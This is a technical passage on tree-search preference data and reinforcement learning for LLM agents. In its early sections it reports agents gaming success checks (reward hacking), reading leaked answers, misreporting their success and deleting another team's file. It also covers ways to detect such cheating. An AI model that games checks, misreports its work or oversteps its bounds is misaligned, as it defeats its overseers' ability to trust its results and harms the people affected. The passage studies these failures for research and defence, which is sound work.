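The agents in these examples could pass by accident. An agent may also look for a way to satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Training on preference pairs carries the same risk if their labels come from the same check.

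The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often current agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In a news report on the results, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

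The test counts cases where an agent interferes with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

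A low cheating rate can still matter in a search. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly and cheats in 0.8% of its attempts. A hundred attempts will include at least one cheat 55% of the time, and if the check accepts it, the only preferred example for that task will be a cheat. Training on it makes cheating more likely in the next round. The tracker tests finished models, so it doesn't show how far the rate would rise over repeated rounds of search and training.

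The share of passes that involved cheating is the more relevant figure for training data. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this share for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the agents passed 41.5% of the time but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Most of the models cheated by finding published solutions or by reading answers left in the test system. Cybersecurity tasks reward finding ways around restrictions, so this rate may be unusually high.

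Cheating seems to be rarer in everyday work. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. These cases are a particular problem for model judges that rely on the agent's own account.

### Program repairs judged by a proof checker

Some tasks allow a much stricter check. In *VeruSteer*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built search trees for repairing Rust programs and used a proof checker called Verus to determine which repairs succeeded. Verus takes a program and a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. It then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs.

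When a proof fails, Verus often reports several types of error at once. Existing repair systems pick one type by a fixed order of priority and have a language model fix it. VeruSteer learns which type to fix next. To collect its training data, it does the following:

1. It starts from a program that Verus can't verify and tries one repair for each type of error reported.
2. It runs Verus on each result and branches again in the same way, for up to five rounds.
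3. It pairs complete paths from the same tree. A path that ends in a verified program beats one that doesn't, and between two verified paths the one with fewer rounds wins.
4. If no path verifies, the path that leaves Verus with the most proved conditions wins. If there is a tie, fewer remaining errors decide it.

One program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$. Verus reports that the total might grow too large for its variable, and that it can't prove that a statement about the running total holds after every pass through the loop. When the size problem is fixed first, as is usual, the program is still unverified after five rounds. In the same tree, a path that starts with the statement about the running total leads to a verified program in five rounds.

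Later in that example, one repair immediately leaves more conditions proved than its sibling, but only the sibling leads to a verified program. Labeling the pair by immediate progress would have marked the wrong repair as better.

The researchers built 3,224 trees and got 18,885 preference pairs from the training trees. They trained a small separate model to choose the error type, using imitation of the preferred paths and a ranking loss with the same $-\log\sigma$ form as DPO. They tested it by following its choices through 1,270 stored trees. The number of verified programs rose from 185 to 194, with 12 gained and 3 lost.

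That is a small gain, but the trees left little room for a larger one. Only 15 trees had a recorded path that succeeded where the usual order failed, so a perfect selector would have reached 200. An exact check can only identify the best path among those the search found.

### What a proof does and doesn't settle

If Verus verifies a program, the program meets its specification, unless Verus has a bug. A persuasive explanation or a lucky test result can't get an incorrect program verified, so Verus avoids most of the false positives that affect web agents, as long as the agent can't edit the specification to make the proof easier.

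Failure to verify is weaker evidence, because the check can reject a correct program. Jiang and colleagues note that a condition may go unproved only because the program lacks the annotations Verus needs to complete the proof.

Comparisons between unverified paths are even weaker. Among the trees with more than one path, 230 contained an alternative that beat the usual order. In 163 of these, no path passed verification, so the preference depended only on progress. VeruSteer also tries each repair only once per situation. The language model might write a better or worse fix on another try, so the preferences can contain chance error even when the check is exact.

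A proof also can't show that the specification itself is right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Verus would correctly verify it. A search that ranks quick successes higher might even choose this program over one that sorts. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, but someone has to notice that this requirement is missing.

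Most agent tasks have no formal specification. A program can prove that a reservation record contains the right date, but no one has written a customer's request for "somewhere quiet" in a form that a proof checker could use.

### Repairing and combining checks

Developers can correct the check before they collect any data. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the repairs removed an overestimate of about 33 percentage points. Researchers have also corrected WebArena several times. For *Surfer 2* (2025), they reviewed the benchmark by hand and corrected 71 mislabeled tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and answers and deterministic checks. Such corrections take expert time for every task, so they suit a fixed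 benchmark better than thousands of automatically generated training tasks.

Another option is to require several checks to agree. In the earlier example with 1,000 attempts, suppose a second check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently. Requiring both to pass leaves 81 real successes and about 2 failures, compared with 90 and 45 for one check. This takes a second evaluation and discards 9 more good trajectories. The benefit is much smaller if both checks rely on the agent's account of what it did, because they will often make the same mistake.

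*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied four checks to 84 attempts that a benchmark had recorded as passes, and only 19 passed all four. For a third to a half of the flagged tasks, only one check found the problem, so omitting any check would have let some doubtful passes through. But a developer who kept only the attempts that passed all four would have lost more than three quarters of the positive examples, some of which may have been genuine.

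A judge can also explore the environment before it decides, like the verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026). That verifier disagreed with the official label on 81 of 814 recorded attempts. In live tests on OSWorld, it accepted 28 attempts that the official check had marked as failures, and the official check was wrong in about 18 of these cases. Exploring takes extra actions for every attempt, and on a live site those actions could have side effects.

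### Hidden tests and inspected samples

For programming tasks, developers can keep some tests hidden so that the agent can't pass by writing code that only handles the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with a model judge and with a program that detects changes to the test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Someone also has to write the hidden tests, and they stop being hidden if their results decide which trajectories the agent trains on, because training then selects for whatever passes them. To tell whether an agent has really improved, a developer needs some tests that aren't used to choose the training data.

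Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants shortcuts and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them, so counting this cheating doesn't require a human or model judge. But an agent that avoids the planted shortcuts might still use one that nobody knows about.

Telling agents not to cheat is easy and helps somewhat. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The wording of the task can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round.

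People can estimate what share of the passes are false by inspecting a random sample. If a third are false, checking about 85 will usually give an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true share. The sample shows whether the data is usable, but it doesn't correct the labels that nobody inspected. False passes are most common on tasks that the agent seldom completes, so a developer with limited time should check passes on those tasks first.

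Many audits instead review only failures, as Dong and colleagues did. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) does too, reviewing every failed attempt and changing the verdict only if there is evidence beyond the agent's own claims. Reviewing only failures recovers good trajectories but does not correct false positives.

Dong and colleagues also tried to save labour by having two models label all 150 attempts first. People then reviewed the 74 attempts where the models disagreed and a sample of 30 where they agreed, so 104 attempts still needed two human reviews each.

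Long attempts are harder to inspect. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes Meta's HackBench, which tests how well models can find cheating in 169 logs of research agents. The agent really cheated in 41 of the logs, and the researchers inserted cheating commands into normal runs to make the other 128. The typical log has more than a million characters, and usually only one of its commands is part of the cheating. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at finding the cheating commands, on a measure that penalizes both missed cheating and false alarms.

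## Which actions and situations the search never covers

Even with a perfect success check, a search can leave gaps in the data. There are four ways this happens:

- The policy never proposes a good action.
- The search drops a good action before finding out where it leads.
- All the actions tried in a situation turn out the same, so there is no pair to store.
- The developer supplies only a few tasks and scenes.

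These gaps are harder to notice than wrong labels, because every stored pair may be correct.

### Actions the policy never proposes

Suppose the policy gives a necessary action a probability of 5%, and the search draws five proposals at each step, as D²PO's does. All five proposals miss the action 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). If the task needs three such actions in a row, the search finds all of them only about 1% of the time, even if it always recognizes the right action and continues from it. Without the search, only one attempt in 8,000 would contain all three actions, so it would take more than 90 separate attempts to match the search's chance of success.

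Drawing more proposals widens coverage slowly. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action at least once, the search needs 59 proposals if the policy proposes that action 5% of the time, and 299 if it proposes it 1% of the time. Most of these proposals repeat the policy's most likely actions. Agent Q's shopping agent had this problem and almost never opened the second page of results.

An agent may still be able to use an action that it no longer proposes. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share a model finds.

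Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and sampled 320 answers per problem. Between training steps 50 and 275, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all solutions that the model found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. They then supplied the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", for openings that the trained model rarely chose. The model completed a solution with the given opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without help. The rate with help had been 11.3% at step 50, so training had made the model better at completing these solutions even though it had almost stopped starting them on its own.

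A search could choose some first moves itself and let the policy continue from there. This is practical where the environment can list the commands it accepts, but harder on a web page with hundreds of links and a text box. Asking the Countdown model to try other methods did not restore the missing solutions, but blending the weights of some of its later layers with their values from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering single-attempt success.

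### Actions the search drops

D²PO's search abandons any action that GPT-4o scores too low. If a task has only one solution, which takes 18 steps, and the judge wrongly drops 5% of good actions, the search keeps the whole path 40% of the time. If the judge drops 10%, the search keeps it 15% of the time. Most household tasks have several solutions, so the search is more likely to keep at least one.

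A judge's errors tend to follow a pattern. If it rates opening a second cabinet as redundant, it will drop that action in every kitchen, and the data will contain no examples of an agent that keeps looking after the first cabinet. Repeating the tree search with the same judge won't add these examples.

Monte Carlo tree search can neglect an action without formally dropping it. In MCTS-EP, the exploration bonus is larger for actions to which the policy assigns higher probability, so the search may end before an unlikely action gets any rollouts. A developer can estimate how often a search misses useful actions by taking a random sample of the dropped or neglected ones, continuing each to the end of the task, and counting how many succeed.

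### Situations that yield no pairs

If every sibling succeeds or every sibling fails, the outcomes give no reason to prefer one. Suppose the policy draws $K$ actions in the same situation and plays each one out once. If a rollout from that situation succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

The table gives this chance for several success rates.

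| Success rate | 4 siblings | 8 siblings | 16 siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

With four siblings, a situation with a 50% success rate is 22 times as likely to yield a pair as one with a 1% rate. Missing the very hard situations leaves out much of what the agent has yet to learn. The search can also miss very easy situations, but this matters little because the agent already handles them. Thresholds that discard pairs with similar values reduce the data further.

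In *TRACE*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula to decide where to run rollouts. When they trained an agent to answer questions that require several searches, many of the tasks and branching points had success rates near 0 or 1.

Equally good actions can also lead to different outcomes through luck, so the situations that yield the most preference pairs are also the ones where chance can create the most false preferences.

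### Many branches from few tasks

Branches of one tree share the actions taken before they split. If a household agent loses track of its goal at step two, 50 branches that start at step five all contain that mistake. They give only one sample of the agent's early choices, while 50 separate attempts would give 50.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap, which Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, applies to rollouts. If $W$ rollouts share a starting point and the correlation between any two outcomes is $\rho$, they provide as much information as

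$$\frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent rollouts. With a correlation of 0.2, 10 rollouts count as 3.6 and 500 count as 5. However many rollouts the search adds, they never count as more than $1/\rho$.

This loss matters when the developer wants to know what works across many situations, but the shared past helps when comparing two siblings. If the policy samples each rollout independently, the rollouts are also independent evidence about the choice at that point in the tree.

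A branch also takes less computation than a full attempt. *R²-Searcher* (2026) estimates that a tree gives about 1.5 times as many complete rollouts for the same computation, since an average branch starts halfway through an attempt. Suppose a developer has enough computation for ten full attempts, a branch takes half as much as a full attempt, and the correlation between rollouts in the same tree is 0.2. Five trees with three rollouts each would count as 10.7 independent rollouts, slightly more than ten separate attempts, while one tree with 19 rollouts would count as only 4.1.

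*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise warns that using fewer trees with more branches increases the number of rollouts but narrows exploration. The difference was small in a test by Zou and colleagues. On the same budget, accuracy on the question-answering task was 50.6% with 1,024 initial attempts of two branches each and 50.3% with 512 attempts of six branches each.

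Neither arrangement adds a new kitchen or a new kind of request. This may be why D²PO stopped improving when Wang and colleagues added more samples from the same kinds of search.

### Pairs from a tree compared with pairs from separate answers

In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a pair of answers is more useful when both begin with the same text. They created 48,000 writing prompts, each with four to six requirements that a program could check, such as a certain number of exclamation marks or a one-sentence summary at the end. They scored each answer by the share of requirements it met.

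Kim and colleagues collected preference pairs by rejection sampling and by tree search. In rejection sampling, the model wrote 64 separate answers to each prompt, and a program paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. In the tree method, MCTS explored four continuations at a time to a maximum depth of five, and the pairs came from siblings, so both answers began with the same text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each kind of pair with DPO, holding the number of pairs and the number of prompts constant within each comparison.

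The table gives results for training on prompts with four requirements. Each score is the percentage of answers to new prompts that met all four requirements.

| Requirements met (preferred, rejected) | Separate answers | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 37.49 | 39.16 |
| 4, 2 | 38.56 | 39.22 |
| 4, 3 | 35.02 | 39.05 |
| 3, 0 | 39.25 | 39.15 |
| 3, 1 | 39.15 | 39.23 |
| 3, 2 | 36.20 | 38.89 |

Tree pairs had the largest advantage over pairs of separate answers when the two answers differed by a single requirement. Separate answers differ in many irrelevant ways, which can hide a small improvement. A shared beginning removes some of those differences. With larger gaps, the advantage was mostly small or absent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gain doesn't justify the complexity of MCTS in ordinary cases, but that tree pairs may be worthwhile when correctness is hard to measure.

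Another experiment varied the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while keeping the amount of data the same. When the rejected answer met three of the four requirements instead of one, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 79.24 to 74.09 for pairs of separate answers and from 79.48 to 75.65 for tree pairs. The size of the gap mattered more than the quality of the preferred answer. Pairs whose answers met three and zero requirements worked about as well as pairs whose answers met four and one. Mixing large and small gaps sometimes worked better than using large gaps alone, so a strict minimum gap could also discard useful pairs.

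Harder prompts were not better training data. Even on test prompts with six requirements, models trained on four-requirement prompts did better than those trained on six-requirement prompts in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. Harder prompts also produced fewer usable pairs.

These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on writing tasks, where no environment changes in response to its actions. The harder tasks are those with more requirements to satisfy at once. A difficult agent task may instead require an action that no easier task would teach.

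### What DPO needs from its data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse how much coverage preference training requires. They treat a whole answer as one action $y$ in a situation $x$, and assume that the reference policy produced the answers in the data. The data covers a policy $\pi$ if, for some constant $C$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \leq C$$

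for every situation and action. If $C$ is 10, for example, the reference policy must give at least 5% probability to any action that $\pi$ would choose half the time.

DPO trains offline, on a fixed dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly unless the data covers every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. In effect, each possible action must have some minimum probability under the reference policy.

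Suppose the reference policy chooses actions A and B but never a third action, D. A policy that chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% has the same DPO loss as one that chooses A 30%, B 20% and D 50%, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. The loss therefore doesn't limit how often the policy chooses D.

The proof shows that DPO can fail even if it has learned the rewards of A and B almost perfectly. If both learned rewards are 0.05 too low and $\beta$ is 0.1, each action's probability is only 61% of its ideal value ($e^{-0.5}$), which leaves 39% for D. A real language model gives almost any text some probability, so D would rarely be completely excluded, but an action with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to appear in a dataset of a few thousand pairs.

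Online methods keep sampling from the current policy during training, so the penalty for drifting from the reference policy discourages D once it starts to appear in the samples. Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that these methods need only partial coverage, meaning coverage of the policies that stay close to the reference. They assume that the learned reward is bounded.

A compromise called HyPO combines the DPO loss on stored pairs with a drift penalty on fresh samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries in 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. The model also drifted less from its reference policy with HyPO than with DPO.

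This remedy takes little work for an agent, because the policy only has to propose actions in stored situations, and nobody has to carry them out or label them. But the penalty discourages D whether it is good or bad, so the search still has to try D to show that it is good. The theory also treats the situations as fixed, while an agent's actions determine which situations it reaches next.

### When the preferred action also becomes less likely

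Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that when DPO lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, an effect they call likelihood displacement, the probability can shift to an answer outside the pair. In one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers in each run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, while "Yes" became more likely.

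The effect can be serious in a larger dataset too. Preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because it moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

This happens because the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. Training pushes the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, so what "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels out, and the remaining direction can point toward a word such as "Yes". Razin and colleagues developed a score for this similarity and used it to remove the most similar pairs from the data. This prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to DPO, as several agent-training methods do.

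*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected answers became much less likely on test prompts as well as on training examples.

Sibling actions may be especially vulnerable because they follow the same history and can differ by a single character, as "open cabinet 3" and "open cabinet 4" do. But Razin and colleagues did not test pairs from a tree, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs with a shared beginning worked slightly better than training on separate answers. A developer could check by measuring the probability of the preferred actions before and after training. Removing all similar pairs would be risky because similar actions can have very different consequences, such as opening the right cabinet or the wrong one.

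Displacement is sometimes useful. Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example in which the best action is missing from the data, and DPO raises its probability by extrapolating from the actions that are present. Suppose a robot working on a tower learns that a medium push is better than a gentle one. Training can then make a hard push more likely than either. This helps if a hard push is better still, but not if it knocks over the tower.

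### Spending rollouts where they add something

If a search runs the same number of rollouts on every task, many go to tasks the agent always solves or always fails. Two systems from 2026 distribute rollouts differently. Both train with reinforcement learning, but a developer collecting preference pairs could distribute rollouts in the same ways.

TRACE, the system from Zou and colleagues, trains a small predictor to estimate the chance of success from what has happened so far. TRACE first gives more attempts to tasks likely to have mixed outcomes, then adds branches where a new continuation is likely to reverse the outcome already seen.

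On mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model and the same rollout budget, TRACE raised the share of tasks with both successes and failures from GRPO's 26.8% to 60.6%. These tasks provide useful comparisons, but accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.1%, possibly because the extra comparisons are between actions that the policy already proposes. TRACE also runs few rollouts on tasks that it predicts the agent will always fail, so it helps least with the hardest tasks.

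*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) gives the most rollouts to the hardest problems. It measures coverage by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Preliminary tests with GRPO varied the number of rollouts per problem from 4 to 16. More rollouts on hard problems raised pass@256, but more on easy problems lowered it, apparently because the model came to rely on a few familiar methods.

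The trees also found a correct answer more often than separate attempts that used the same number of tokens. The results depended considerably on where the branches started. The search solved 17.3% of problems when it branched at the sentences where the model was most uncertain, 13.3% when it branched at regular intervals, and 10.0% when it branched at random points. Branching at the most uncertain single tokens gave only 12.0%, because those tokens were often close together.

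DATPO starts with a few separate attempts on a problem and adds more branches the more often these fail. It also gives a bonus to successful branches that differ in meaning from their siblings. TreeRL, an earlier method, gives every problem the same number of branches. The table shows average percentages over five sets of mathematics problems. All the trained versions used similar numbers of tokens. For pass@k, k is 8 attempts on one set and 64 on the others.

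| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | TreeRL | DATPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | one attempt | 7.6 | 20.7 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | pass@k | 37.3 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | one attempt | 12.5 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | pass@k | 51.2 | 58.3 | 56.7 | 60.4 |

Branching alone did not widen coverage, since TreeRL had a lower pass@k than GRPO with both models. The gains came from DATPO's combination of harder problems, better branching points and the diversity bonus. The bonus probably contributed little, since removing it in a test on one of the sets lowered pass@8 only from 81.7% to 81.4%. Yu and colleagues tested only small models on mathematics, where branching doesn't require restoring an environment.

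### Whether learning from its own successes narrows an agent

In each new round, the search draws its proposals from a policy that trained on earlier successes. If training makes the policy repeat itself, the next search has fewer actions to compare. Most of the evidence that training has this effect comes from reinforcement learning, which also makes a model more likely to repeat actions that succeeded.

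*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often reduced the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts. The original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, while imitating a stronger model could add new reasoning. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's answers to the same prompt become more alike in wording, logic and meaning as training goes on.

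Later work shows that the overall decline can hide real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual mathematics problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that it had originally failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Much of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7%.

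They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't add to pass@256. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. On these problems, the model learned only by making its failed answers less likely. DPO on outcome-based pairs couldn't use these problems, because without a success there is no preferred answer.

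Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a small, direct test on agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 200 questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on expert trajectories. They then gave the original model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, the reinforcement learning version 81 and the SFT version 73.

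Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one relative to the original model, which could easily be chance. Its advantage over SFT is more convincing, since nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after SFT. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. On questions whose two searches were independent, both methods solved a few more than the original model.

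Imitation narrowed the search agent on questions with dependent steps, but in Countdown, an SFT model found more than twice the share of solutions found by the model trained with reinforcement learning. A developer can check for narrowing by giving the agent many attempts at the same held-out tasks before and after each round, and listing which tasks it gained and lost. The single-attempt success rate won't reveal narrowing, since it can rise while the agent loses tasks it used to solve occasionally.

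## Comparing branches during reinforcement learning instead of storing pairs

A stored preference pair reflects the policy that produced it. Suppose a household agent used to put down the plate too early, and a search recorded many pairs that penalize this mistake. Those pairs stay in the dataset after the agent has stopped making the mistake, while the dataset has no pairs for its newer mistakes. The action values also become outdated as the policy improves. Methods such as MCTS-EP deal with this by searching again after each round of DPO.

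In reinforcement learning, a round can be as short as one batch of tasks. The current policy grows a small tree for each task. A program compares the branches and uses the results to update the policy directly. It then discards the trees and starts again with the updated policy.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) did not work when the company DeepSeek tried it in training its R1 reasoning model, and gives two reasons. First, text offers vastly more continuations than a board game offers moves. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each node, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre ones. Second, the search relied on a value model, which predicts how well a partial answer will turn out, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that kept improving. The paper adds that these failures don't rule out the approach,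 and later that year *DeepSearch* (2025) again used MCTS in reinforcement learning for reasoning.

The first problem is much smaller for an agent with few actions. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{50}$ sequences, while five moves in a puzzle with four directions can form only 1,024. A web agent is in between, because it can type any query. The search avoids the second problem if it plays every branch to the end and uses the outcome, although this takes more rollouts.

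DeepSeek also objected to process judges because general reasoning has no obvious steps, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, and the policy learns to exploit the judge. An agent's actions can serve as the steps, and outcomes offer another way to value each one. But if the search relies on a model judge, the policy can still learn to exploit that judge.

### Branching at complete steps

Standard MCTS has a practical drawback too. It uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next one, while the software that runs language models is fastest when it writes many texts at once. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the main reason why few developers use MCTS during reinforcement learning. Its own method from September 2025, Tree-GRPO, replaces the selection rule with random choice:

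1. The policy makes $M$ complete attempts at a task in parallel. Each becomes the trunk of a tree.
2. The program picks $N$ random steps from each attempt, leaving out the final answer. A step is a piece of reasoning, an action and the observation that follows.
3. The policy continues from each chosen step to the end of the task, and the program scores the result.

Each continuation takes about half as much compute as a full attempt, so with $M = 2$ and $N = 2$ the program gets six scored attempts for the compute of four full ones. Going back to an earlier step is easy in these experiments because the agent's only tool is a search engine. The program gives the policy the earlier text again and has no files or shopping basket to restore.

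Like GRPO, the method compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the average of a group:

$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

$A$ is the attempt's advantage. Tree-GRPO calculates it once within the tree and once across all the trees for the task, then adds the two. Suppose two of three attempts in the first tree succeed, and one of three in the second. Across all six attempts, a success has an advantage of 1 and a failure −1. Within the first tree, each success gets 0.71 and the failure −1.41, while in the second the success gets 1.41 and each failure −0.71. A success therefore has a total advantage of 1.71 in the first tree and 2.41 in the second, where successes are rarer.

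The within-tree advantages add up to zero, so they nearly cancel out on steps that every attempt in the tree shares, and they mainly affect the steps after a branch. The cancellation isn't exact because the method also divides by each attempt's length. The comparison across trees still gives shared steps some credit, and it provides a signal when every attempt in one tree ends the same way.

### The link to DPO

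The paper proves that the within-tree objective changes the policy in the same direction as DPO on sibling steps. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy succeeds from a given node. The two gradients, the changes to the parameters that raise each objective fastest, are

$$g_{\text{DPO}} = (1-p)\,D \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_{\text{tree}} = p(1-p)\,D$$

where $D = \nabla \log p - \nabla \log (1-p)$. $D$ makes success more likely and failure less likely, so the two methods differ only in how hard they push.

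The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Rewards are either 1 or 0. All successful continuations count as one option and all failures as another, with probabilities that add up to 1.
- The DPO loss has $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy.
- The baseline is the true success probability rather than an average over a few samples.
- The advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation. If it were, the weight $p(1-p)$ would become its square root.

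Under these assumptions, the DPO objective simplifies to $\log p$ and the tree objective to $p$. Both increase the chance of success, but DPO gives more weight to situations where the agent usually fails. At $p = 0.1$, its weight is 0.9, compared with 0.09 for the tree method. At $p = 0.9$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.09. DPO's extra weight on hard situations helps only if the data contains a successful attempt to compare with in those situations.

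Despite this result, training on stored pairs and training on fresh trees may produce different agents. Ordinary DPO keeps the same reference policy throughout training, and its pairs still record the choices of an older policy.

### What branching added at equal cost

The table compares Tree-GRPO with GRPO on questions that require facts from several documents. Each score is the percentage of answers that match exactly, averaged over four test sets. Both methods had a training budget of about four full attempts per question.

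| Model | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.8 | 45.3 |

On questions that need only one document, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.1 points. The trees for these questions are usually only two steps deep, so there is little to compare. With Qwen2.5-3B, Tree-GRPO on a budget of four attempts beat GRPO's score of 33.9 on a budget of sixteen.

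The comparison across trees alone scored 33.8, so about two of the five points gained by Qwen2.5-3B came from having more attempts within the same budget. Adding the comparison within trees gave the other three. Used alone, the within-tree comparison scored 34.6 with seven attempts per tree, but with three attempts training collapsed because the averages were too noisy.

The choice of where to branch matters even more. When the program branched at random tokens instead of complete steps, the score fell to 22.2, almost ten points below GRPO without branching. This supports the idea that branching at whole actions makes tree search practical for agents.

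### A target that tells training when to stop

Even fresh trees become slightly outdated while they are being used for training. A program typically collects trees for a whole batch of tasks, splits the batch into blocks, and updates the policy after each block. By the fourth block, the policy has changed three times. Zou, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) address this with TreeOPSD, presented in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Several of them also worked on TRACE.

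TreeOPSD makes four complete attempts at each task and branches twice from random turns of each. This gives 12 scored attempts for the compute of eight complete ones. It standardizes the 12 rewards as GRPO does, then propagates them back up the tree. The value $V$ of a turn is a weighted average of the values of the turns that follow it, with more weight on turns the policy considered more probable. The formula doesn't correct these weights for length. If two turns both have an average token probability of 0.9 but one is 50 tokens longer, the longer one gets only about 0.5% of the weight.

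The program then gives each turn a fixed target:

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{V}{\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ depends on the number of attempts and is about 12.7 here. The program measures how far the policy has moved with $p = r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the average factor by which the probabilities of the turn's tokens have changed since the program collected the tree. This $p$ is on the same scale as the target $q$ and is not a chance of success. At first $r = 1$, so $p = 1/2$. The push on the turn is $\tau(q - p)$, which starts at $V$, shrinks as $p$ approaches $q$, and changes sign if $p$ goes past it.

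Suppose half of the 12 attempts succeed, including every attempt that passes through a certain turn. That turn has a value of 0.96 and a target of 0.575. The policy reaches the target when the turn's tokens have become 1.36 times as likely on average. With the default settings, no target requires a factor above 3 or below one third.

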